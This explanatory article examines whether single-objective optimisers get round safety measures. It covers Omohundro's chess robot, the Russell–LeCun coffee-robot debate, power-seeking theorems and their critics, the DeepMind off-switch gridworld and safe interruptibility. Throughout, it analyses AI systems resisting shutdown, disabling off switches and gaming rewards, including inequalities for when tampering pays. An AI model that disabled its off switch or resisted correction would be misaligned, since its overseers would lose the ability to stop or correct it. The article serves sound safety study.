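# Do systems that optimise one objective, with no side constraints, get round safety measures?

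## The claim, its origin and its terms

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, "without special precautions", a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for other people's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, quotes the passage. Omohundro's argument is an early and much-repeated example of a more general claim, that a system optimising a single objective has a reason to get round any safety measure that stops it from doing better on that objective. Engineers build or train such a system to make one number, such as games won, as large as possible. A safety measure here is anything people add to limit, check or stop a system, such as an off switch, a filter, a cap on resources, a supervisor or a written rule.

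### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro presented the argument in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript he published, defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He then borrowed from economics the idea of a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each action open to it, a system that maximises expected utility multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

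The chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It can't win any while unplugged, so actions that lead to unplugging get a very low total and actions that prevent it get a higher one. This calculation doesn't require anger, fear or a wish to live. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) pointed out that nothing in the chess utility function "gives a negative weight to murder", so if the roboticist seems likely to keep trying to unplug the robot, killing the roboticist also gets a higher total.

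He called such tendencies "drives", and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-protection, self-improvement, rationality, the acquisition and efficient use of resources, and the protection of the utility function against change or counterfeit. "Drive" suggests an urge, which the argument doesn't require. "Instrumental incentive" is a more neutral term for a reason to do something only because it helps the objective.

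Eight years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when turned off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He gave the other drives the same form. A chess-playing machine should acquire resources because they help it play, resist changes to its goal because a changed goal would mean less chess, and copy itself because the copies can play too. He allowed exceptions for what he called "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He also recalled that his early audiences were hostile, and that some people accused him of anthropomorphism or said that the argument applied only to evolved or emotional creatures. These objections miss the argument as he stated it, which depends on how much good chess each action leads to and doesn't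 assume that the machine fears death.

The argument has since entered the standard textbook of the field. An earlier edition, which the blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* excerpts, mentions Omohundro's chess program and attaches a condition: even a program meant only for chess needs safeguards if its makers give it the capability to learn and to alter itself. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* goes further and speaks in its authors' own voice. A chess machine able to "reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard" might blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig call this behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective for the machine". (Russell has a still shorter version about a robot sent for coffee,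 which *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) cites.)

Omohundro's argument and the textbook's both draw consequences from a definition, and neither includes an experiment. How widely the conclusion applies therefore depends on how many real systems fit the definition.

### Objectives, learning and constraints

Chess is an unusual task because it has a built-in objective. Russell and Norvig contrast it with driving, where an objective such as "arrive safely" is hard to specify. Every trip carries some risk, so a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage. Designers therefore settle for a number they can compute, which may leave out things they care about.

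In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, to increase its total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns reward for moving the mug nearer the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Breakage counts only because somebody included it in the reward. Reinforcement learning is now also used to train language models, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as rewarding a model's desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

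Evolutionary search has no learner. A program generates a population of candidate designs, computes a fitness score for each, discards the worst, and copies the best with small random changes, often for thousands of generations. If a design happens to defeat a limit and scores higher as a result, the program copies it more, so the trait spreads. No candidate has to represent the goal or foresee anything. Both methods produce what can be called a single-objective optimiser, a system whose behaviour is selected only by how well it does on one objective.

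Designers have two broad ways to account for unwanted behaviour that the objective ignores. They can subtract a penalty from the score whenever the behaviour occurs, or they can impose a side constraint, a condition that behaviour must meet however much breaking it would raise the score. Let J be the expected score of a policy and C the amount of unwanted behaviour it contains. With a penalty, the optimiser maximises J − λC, where λ is the penalty per unit of C, so unwanted behaviour still improves the result if it adds more to J than the penalty subtracts. With a side constraint, the optimiser maximises J alone, but only among policies for which C is at most K.

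*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a case small enough to check by hand. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor awards one point for each cell that does not look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same point as removing it. Osei's penalty subtracts two points for each use of the rug, so covering a dirty cell loses one point overall. If the sensor awarded three points per cell, covering one would gain a point despite the penalty.

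A hard cap would work differently. Each point the robot gains on the sensor comes from dirt that it delivers, dirt that it covers, or dirt that it picks up and never delivers. Count the last two as tricks, and

sensor points gained = deliveries + tricks.

If the program allows at most K tricks in an episode, the number of deliveries must be at least the sensor points gained minus K. This minimum holds in every episode, whereas a penalty only discourages tricks on average. Osei proved the minimum but trained only the penalised robot, calling the method "constrained reinforcement learning". Both approaches are commonly called this because programmers often use a penalty to enforce a constraint, so readers have to check the formula to know which one a paper uses.

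The last two terms, "narrow" and "general-purpose", describe a system's breadth. A narrow system's inputs, actions and training cover one task. A conventional chess engine, for example, receives a position and returns a move. General-purpose systems, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, "can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts". Omohundro's robot fits neither description well. Its objective is as narrow as a chess engine's, but in the argument it knows about plugs, roboticists and banks. Much of the disagreement about the robot arises because some readers picture a chess engine and others picture a general planner with a chess engine's objective.

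### Four conditions

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true of a system and a safety measure:

1. Omission: the objective gives the measure no value.
2. Gain: defeating the measure raises the expected score.
3. Reach: some behaviour available to the system defeats it.
4. Discovery: search or learning finds that behaviour.

The conclusion, that the system will get round the measure, follows only where all four hold.

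Omohundro's remark about murder describes an omission. The chess function has no term for harm, which is different from favouring it, and no term for the off switch. A penalty for tampering with the switch adds a term for it. The robot may still tamper if the gain is large enough, but we can no longer infer that it will just from the fact that it is built to win.

Gain refers to the middle clause of the 2016 sentence, that a machine that is off plays no chess. Whether disabling an off switch brings a gain depends on the amounts involved. If a robot would win ten more games but has an even chance of being switched off before the first, the switch lowers its expected wins by five. Disabling the switch raises its score if the effort takes less time than winning five games would, and lowers it if the effort takes more. Philosophers disagree about how often this calculation favours survival across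 goals in general. Clark reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who finds that an agent with randomly selected desires has at most an even chance of making choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that, whatever holds for random goals, an early shutdown is worse for any goal that needs the agent to keep running. That reply works for chess, but it implies that gain has to be established separately for each goal. Clark also accepts that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

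Reach, meaning the actions available to a system, is easy to overlook in a story about a robot, because the robot is assumed to have arms. Clark argues that the value of weakening human control is an incentive where some action would achieve that at a net benefit, and merely "a regret where none is available". A chess engine that can only output legal moves appears to have no such action, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that the engine's goals have no meaning beyond the moves it searches.

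Whether a system finds a way round a safety measure depends on how it arrives at its behaviour. In Osei's grid, covering dirt takes one action, so a robot trying actions at random soon finds it. To deliver dirt, the robot must go to it, pick it up, take it to the bin and put it down. The robot trained only on the sensor score ended with 23 of a possible 24 points without delivering anything. If covering dirt had required the long sequence and delivering it a single action, the same training might well have produced a robot that delivered the dirt. A system that plans, by contrast, can work out a long sequence without first finding it by chance.

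Omohundro assumed a planner, a system with some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and said it would treat operating-system barriers against self-modification as "problems to solve". He therefore assumed both reach and discovery. The textbook also assumes them, since it specifies a machine that can reason (discovery) and act (reach) beyond the board. Both arguments mainly concern omission and gain, and reach and discovery still have to be shown for any actual system.

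### Three behaviours that often share a name

A courier paid by the parcel who parks across a wheelchair ramp, because nobody counts blocked ramps, is ignoring an unscored hazard. A child who pushes toys under the bed because their parents will inspect the bedroom floor is gaming a score. A machinist on piece rates who tapes down the switch on a press guard, so the press will run with the guard open, is circumventing a safety measure.

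Only the machinist's workplace contains a device installed for safety, and the machinist disables it by taping down the switch. A system can also avoid a safety measure, or comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. Certain diesel cars did the latter by detecting emissions tests and running differently during them, although human engineers had presumably devised the trick.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests these behaviours separately. The DeepMind team built small simulated worlds, each with a visible reward, which the learning program receives, and a hidden "performance function", which measures what the designers wanted. In one world, which tests for side effects, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where it cannot be retrieved. Another tests for reward gaming, the exploitation of errors in the reward itself. Two more contain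 safety measures. In one, the program can use a button to disable an interruption mechanism. In the other, a supervisor, when present, punishes the program for taking a forbidden shortcut. The paper classes all four as "specification problems" because in each the visible reward leaves out something the hidden function includes. The class therefore includes problems in which there is no safety measure to get round.

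Later work often groups these cases together. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the same worlds, including the off switch and box-pushing, and labels them all reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, but its example is a drone that collects reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. Nobody scored the battery, so the drone is the same kind of case as the courier. Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking an environment's intended constraints, but they use "hack" for both. Some of those constraints are also "unarticulated", meaning that developers took them for granted and never built them, so they are hardly safety measures.

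The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because many of the famous examples are of gamed scores. This is usually called specification gaming, which *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), following the researcher Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues, defines as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never completes a lap, and a simulated gardener uses a bucket to make dry tomatoes look watered. Osei's rug is another example. None of these cases involved a safeguard against harm, so they are good evidence that optimisers find behaviour their designers did not foresee, but weak evidence that optimisers defeat safeguards.

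The categories overlap when the safety check itself produces the score. Osei mentions software that designs biological sequences and is scored by an automated toxicity screen. If the software produces a toxic sequence that passes the screen, it has both gamed the score and got round the safeguard.

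## When getting round a safety measure raises the score

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in an opinion piece called "Don't fear the Terminator" that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell answered under LeCun's Facebook post with a decision problem about coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed.

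### The coffee robot

Russell described a problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

The mathematics is easier to judge with the costs put in. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. Disabling the switch (or the human) costs c, measured in coffee, for the time and energy it takes. The attempt also fails with chance r, and then the robot loses everything. The expected scores are:

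- leave the switch alone: 1 − p
- disable the switch: 1 − r − c

Disabling the switch therefore raises the score only if p > c + r. Suppose the robot faces a 5% chance of shutdown, tampering lowers its score by 1% of the value of a coffee, and the attempt fails 2% of the time. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.95 and disabling it scores 0.97, so the robot should disable it. If the attempt fails 10% of the time, disabling the switch scores only 0.89, so the robot should leave it alone.

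Russell's "however small" holds only if c and r are exactly zero. They are in his problem, because pressing the button loses no reward and always works. A slight delay is enough to change the answer. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future reward, multiplying it by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step that passes. If γ is 0.99 and pressing the button takes one step, pressing it reduces the coffee's value by 1%, so a robot with a 0.5% risk of shutdown gets more expected reward by leaving the human alone.

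The size of the task matters too. If the robot stands to deliver V coffees instead of one, disabling pays when p > c/V + r. With a thousand coffees at stake, a cost of 0.01 shrinks to a hundred-thousandth of the total, while the risk of failure counts for as much as before. Large or long-running objectives can therefore make the effort of tampering negligible, but they do nothing to make a dangerous attempt safer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a related result, which Clark cites: under mild conditions, agents will often pay to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and the price they will tolerate rises with their patience, meaning how little they discount the future. (The words "or cause" matter, since some objectives favour being off.)

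### Retaliation and finished tasks

Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the best way to get coffee. Attacking humans is a considerable risk for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because they will retaliate and might build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. LeCun added that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win, given similar computing resources. These are all claims that r is large. If they are right, they matter a lot, because r matters no less when the stakes are higher.

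Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. This is a fair defence of the toy problem, but LeCun and Zador were writing about real machines, for which somebody has to estimate c and r.

The second half of Zador's objection is weaker here. He argued that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives to killing anyone, "like putting up an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". This is a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill people, but not that it would defeat the switch, since the forcefield does that. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also one of the things to avoid. The exchange shows that r depends on the method used. Assaulting the operator and quietly cutting a wire at night have very different chances of failure, and an optimiser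 that could do either would choose the one that reduced its expected score less. Having more methods to choose from can make that reduction smaller but never larger. Retaliation therefore protects an off switch only if people would notice any workable method of defeating it in time to respond.

The chance of shutdown also depends on what the robot does. Clark lists four ways a system could respond to people who can override it: comply with them, make itself indispensable to them, influence them, or remove them. Removing them has an added drawback, because the same people supply the machine's power and parts. Clark also concedes that people may have so little reason to override a well-behaved system that the other three responses would each lose more than they gain, and then compliance scores best. In the coffee problem, this happens if p is one in a thousand and every available trick lowers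 the robot's score by more than that.

LeCun's first reply to Russell was that the incentive ends with the task: "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." He is right about what happens after delivery, because V is then zero and disabling the switch would only lower the score. Doubt about whether the coffee arrived changes little. If the robot is 99.9% sure that it did, staying on to check adds at most a thousandth of a coffee's value to the expected score. But people want an off switch they can use while the robot is still working, and it still has the incentive then. Many objectives also never finish, since Omohundro's chess robot can always win another game and a company can always make more profit.

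LeCun thought it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and he wanted a mechanism for adding new terms when bad behaviour appeared. Russell answered that people build machines with faulty objectives all the time, and gave the example of LeCun's employer, Facebook, which had once maximised clickthroughs. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, and that such corrections were unremarkable. But the coffee problem also applies to LeCun's mechanism. A robot whose owner gives it a different objective will fetch less coffee, much as if the owner had switched it off, so the inequality applies to this safety measure too.

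### How many objectives favour staying on

The coffee robot's one objective was chosen to make the point. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general claim, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that certain means, such as survival, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Neither Russell nor LeCun had a way to determine how wide the range is.

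*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. Such a model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number.

For example, a robot at its dock can either switch itself off for good or go out and settle in the kitchen or the garden. Its score is its average reward over unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. The three rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the dock, kitchen and garden in six ways.

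| Reward for off | Reward for kitchen | Reward for garden | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | garden |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | garden |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. With three live places and four different rewards, it is best in 18 of the 24 cases, and with n live places it is best in n/(n + 1) of them.

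The claim that "most reward functions" favour staying on is about the distinct versions of a reward function that can be made by shuffling its numbers among the states. Turner and colleagues call the set of these versions the function's orbit. They proved that, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour ending up somewhere other than off as favour ending up off. The reverse claim fails if there are at least two other places to settle. The result therefore concerns proportions within each orbit and doesn't give the probability that a human designer will write down any particular version.

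The proof pairs each version in which off is the best option with one in which the kitchen is best, by swapping the rewards for the two. This requires a symmetry in the environment. It must be possible to swap the names of some states in pairs so that the options on the larger side include a copy of those on the smaller side. This is easy with a single shutdown state, because any live state in which the robot can remain will serve as the copy. If the robot discounts future reward, whole paths have to match, including the time each takes, and Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries needed as "hard-to-satisfy". Irregular randomness in the environment can also prevent a match.

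The swap also works for end states other than shutdown. In the table, four of the six cases favour ending up somewhere other than the kitchen. Turner and colleagues likewise note that a robot idling in the centre of a room will tend not to stay at that particular spot, though it may well pass through. Shutdown differs because a robot that enters the off state stays there, so a robot that tends not to end there must also tend not to enter.

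They also gave "power" a definition, roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best score obtainable from a state. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best discounted score obtainable starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E averages over reward functions. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The kitchen, from which the robot can still choose the garden, has 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

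The action that gives more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One action keeps three final states within reach and so gives more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the other). The other action leads more directly to two of those three states, and it is optimal with probability 2/3 because the first action is a detour for most rewards.

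They proved their theorems only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffled versions are more likely than others, and that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" anything about hypothetical superintelligent agents.

The theorem also differs from the coffee robot case in that staying on is simply an action the agent can choose. The model has no human reaching for a switch, and no penalty for stopping one. The theorem therefore counts the objectives for which being on is worth more than being off. The gain condition requires this, but it also requires p > c + r. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Over unlimited time, a one-off loss does disappear from the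 average, so c drops out. The risk r remains, so the inference holds only where trying to stop the humans is less likely to end in shutdown than leaving them alone.

### Imperfect optimisers and learned goals

Real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not require optimality. They imagined Pac-Man at a fork, with a ghost that would kill him to the left and an apple and a cherry to the right. A decision rule takes some input, such as a utility function, and chooses where he goes. Suppose that for every input that leads the rule to the ghost, n distinct rearrangements of that input lead it to the fruit, and that different inputs stay different when rearranged. Then, among all the rearrangements of any one input, at least n times as many lead to the fruit as to the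 ghost. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule "retargetable".

A rule that maximises utility qualifies, with n equal to 2, as in the table above. A rule that reads a number from one to six and picks the ghost only on a one also qualifies, but a "stubborn" rule that always picks the ghost does not. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has five possible first moves, a rule that picks the move with the highest reward chooses something other than "down" for at least four times as many inputs as it chooses "down".

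This makes the theorem more general, since a training process can be retargetable even if the policies it produces are mediocre. But the theorem also covers a rule that picks an outcome uniformly at random. With two fruits and one ghost, that rule reaches a fruit two times in three, even though it has no objective that survival could serve. The theorem's conclusion therefore can't by itself be evidence of an incentive. It shows that outcomes with many variants are common across the settings of a flexible procedure, but not whether a particular system gains by defeating its off switch.

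Another objection to the original theorem is that training does not pick a system's goals at random from all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit everything it did in training, but if someone then moves the coin, an agent that learned to reach the end will run past it.

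The trained agent then faces a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited. Because these states played no part in training, their rewards can take any non-negative values without affecting how well a goal fits the training data. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a live state the agent can keep returning to gives a new goal that fits the data equally well. The new goal favours staying on, since the agent collects the live state's reward repeatedly and the shutdown state's only once. If there are n such live states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

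The result depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, every compatible goal must be equally likely, and rewards must never be negative. The agent must also discount the future only slightly and be unable to reach any state it saw in training from the new situation. Two of these assumptions suggest ways to avoid the result. If designers include shutdowns in training, the reward for the shutdown state is no longer free to vary, and the swap may produce a goal that doesn't fit the training. Designers also often give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it hurry, and if staying on brings only such penalties, the agent can stop them by shutting down.

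### Gallow, Thorstad and Clark

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) disputes Bostrom's step from "survival would help" to "the agent will pursue survival". A billion dollars would help with many ends, Gallow notes, but trying to get it is a poor choice because of the time needed and the likelihood of failure. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way, because that would delay the delivery. The time needed and the likelihood of failure are more general versions of the terms c and r in the coffee problem.

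Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires has no better than an even chance of preferring survival comes from a model of a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. In the model, the value Sia places on each way the world could go is random and independent of the others, and each value is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such as letting people switch her off and stopping them, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

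This differs from the n/(n + 1) of the theorems because the robot in the table still has a choice to make after it goes out, so off is the best outcome only if its reward is higher than both of the others. Gallow's model gives the same answer for choices of that kind. He accepts that there is a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but denies that this is a bias towards survival. For example, suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if she lives. Since playing opens up more future choices, she will probably play if she settles on a plan and sticks to it.

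He finds two other biases, one towards acts that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's argument works against anyone who expects an agent with unknown goals to seek survival, but it is weaker against the chess robot. Gallow sets aside the idea that a system trained for a task is likely to want to do that task, but with a single-objective optimiser we know the objective, or at least the score that selected its behaviour. If that score is games won, there are no random goals to average over. The argument is stronger against Krakovna and Kramar, because they assume that training picks at random among the goals it leaves open.

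Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis more finely, into three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, much more strongly, that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not establish the third claim. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. That is a fair point about agents with several values. A single-objective optimiser has no such values unless its designers put them in the objective, so applying Thorstad's reply to it amounts to denying the omission condition.

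He makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that it concerns avoiding shutdown, while the catastrophe argument depends on agents that set out to disempower people. This objection matters a good deal for predictions of catastrophe, but it hardly affects the narrower question of whether systems avoid being switched off.

The other two do affect off switches. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem then favours Dreamland. In the robot example, if the single off state is replaced with nine distinguishable ones, an off state is the best place to end up in nine elevenths of the shuffled versions. One could accept this and conclude that the danger has an easy fix. One could also answer that a sophisticated agent would value all nine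 about equally, as variants of being off, in which case counting states was never a guide to behaviour. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, which is more damaging because it means that the fraction n/(n + 1) depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Upbringing and learning, not luck, kept that person from having the reverse values, and listing more crimes the person might have favoured does not make the reverse likelier. Similarly, we can infer little about a given system from the number of shuffled reward functions that favour staying on until someone shows that the system's training could easily have produced one of them.

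*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs "substantial additional assumptions" to show that shutting systems down will be catastrophically difficult. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally defends instrumental convergence, but allows that its results may predict little about behaviour. It says they should predict more where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The coffee inequality suggests one reason. An agent with that much power has little retaliation to fear, so r is close to zero.

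Clark replies to Gallow that an early shutdown is worse for any goal that needs the agent to keep running. For one fixed goal, let X* be the expected attainment if people never intervened, v their propensity to intervene, and d(v) the expected loss that results. Expected attainment is then X* − d(v), which falls as v rises. Clark is defending the direction of the incentive for each goal separately, so the argument needs no count of goals or probability distribution over them. Thorstad's objection to shuffled values does not apply either, because Clark does not shuffle values.

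The reply does not cover a robot that can set a coffee machine on a timer and then be switched off before the coffee is ready. It also holds only if the agent expects interventions to do nothing but harm its goal. Clark calls such an agent "settled" and points out that an agent can be certain of its goal without being settled. A robot may know its goal exactly and still spill the coffee. If it expects people to catch some of its mistakes, their ability to intervene may help it more than the interruptions hinder it.

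We can add this to the coffee problem as one more term. Let b be the amount by which the chance of delivery falls when nobody can step in to correct the robot. Disabling the switch now raises the expected score only if p > c + r + b. In the earlier example, with p at 5%, c at 1% and r at 2%, the robot should have disabled the switch. If human correction saves even 3% of deliveries, it should leave the switch alone. But a planning robot acts on its own estimate of b, and if it overrates its reliability and sets b too low, it will disable the switch anyway. A system that learns by trial and error makes no such estimate. Whether it disables the switch depends on the rewards it happened to collect in training and on how its learning algorithm treats episodes in which somebody switched it off.

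## Which learning algorithms come to disable an off switch

In 2017 DeepMind trained two learning programs on the same reward in one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a small simulated world where disabling an off switch raised the score. One learned to disable the switch and the other did not. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since both programs used networks with only two layers of 100 artificial neurons. It is still a clean test of the discovery condition, because the other three conditions hold by design.

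### The off-switch gridworld

A simulated robot walks through a warehouse to a goal. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The path runs through a narrow corridor, where one tile halts the robot half the time. A halted robot stays on the tile until the episode ends and keeps losing a point per step. The robot can disable the halt by first taking a detour to step on a button.

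Suppose the direct path takes n steps, the detour adds d steps, and the tile halts the robot with probability q. The expected scores are:

- leave the button alone: (1 − q)(50 − n) − 100q
- press the button: 50 − n − d

Pressing therefore gains q(150 − n) − d. Leike and colleagues mention that using the button makes a difference of only 4 points in their plots, which suggests a detour of four steps. With d = 4 and, for illustration, n = 7, pressing raises the expected score once the chance of a halt exceeds about 3%. At the actual 50%, the expected score rises from −28.5 to 39, a gain of 67.5 points. The programs discounted future reward by 1% a step, which reduces the gain to about 46. The button always works and nobody steps in to correct the robot's mistakes, so the terms r and b from the coffee problem are both zero.

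Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for 1 million steps each from 20 random seeds. They dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow learned to walk straight down the corridor, which lost it 67.5 points an episode with the illustrative lengths.

### How a forced move enters the calculation

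Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the program takes action a in situation s. After each step they move this estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning, the method on which Rainbow builds, takes the value of the best action available in the next situation:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

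Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, takes the value of the action that actually comes next:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is that action.

Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa and A2C are "on-policy", which means they learn the value of the policy they are following, including the effects of any mistakes and interruptions.

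The halting tile is now four steps along the seven-step path, three steps from the goal. A robot that continues from the tile scores another 47 points, and a halted one loses 96. The halt works by replacing the robot's chosen move, left towards the goal, with a move up into a wall. Sarsa values arriving on the tile at the average of the two outcomes, −24.5, which makes the detour to the button worthwhile. Q-learning uses only the value of the best move from the tile. The halts lower its estimate for "up", but "left" is still worth 47, because the robot went on to the goal whenever it actually moved left. Q-learning therefore values the tile as if halts never happened, so it estimates that the detour to the button would add four steps for no benefit.

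This works only if the program records the move that was actually executed. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that during a halt it updated its estimate for the executed move (up) and not the one it had proposed (left). Without the change, each halted episode would have counted dozens of failures against "left", and Rainbow too would have given the corridor a low value. They also limited Rainbow's updates to one step of reward at a time. The usual version adds up several steps, which makes it partly on-policy, and in another of the gridworlds three steps were enough to change what it learned. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch therefore depended on details of its set-up that someone tuning it for a higher score might well change.

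### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) provides the theory behind the test. It describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside, which avoids the shutdown without touching the off switch.

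Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. If π is the robot's own policy and π_INT the one that the operator imposes, the robot takes action a in situation s with probability

(1 − θI(s)) · π(a|s) + θI(s) · π_INT(a|s).

I(s) is the chance that the situation s calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often that interruption takes effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an operator can interrupt any policy this way, but that doing so may change what the program learns. A learner is *safely* interruptible if this change fades with training, so that its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world where nobody interrupts it again.

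Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states. In the first, the program can get a reward of 0.9 per step for ever. It can get 1 per step by moving to the second, but there the operator sometimes forces an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half of the time. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where the operator does not interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa's update rule. Their version, "Safe Sarsa", updates using a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

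The proofs require the program to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which a fully reliable off switch could prevent. So θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1 and rise towards it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption fails one time in ten on the 100th visit to a situation and one time in a hundred on the 10,000th. An off switch designed to fail occasionally is hard to accept in an emergency. Clark describes the guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", meaning that it covers particular learning rules after unlimited training, not every agent that might be deployed.

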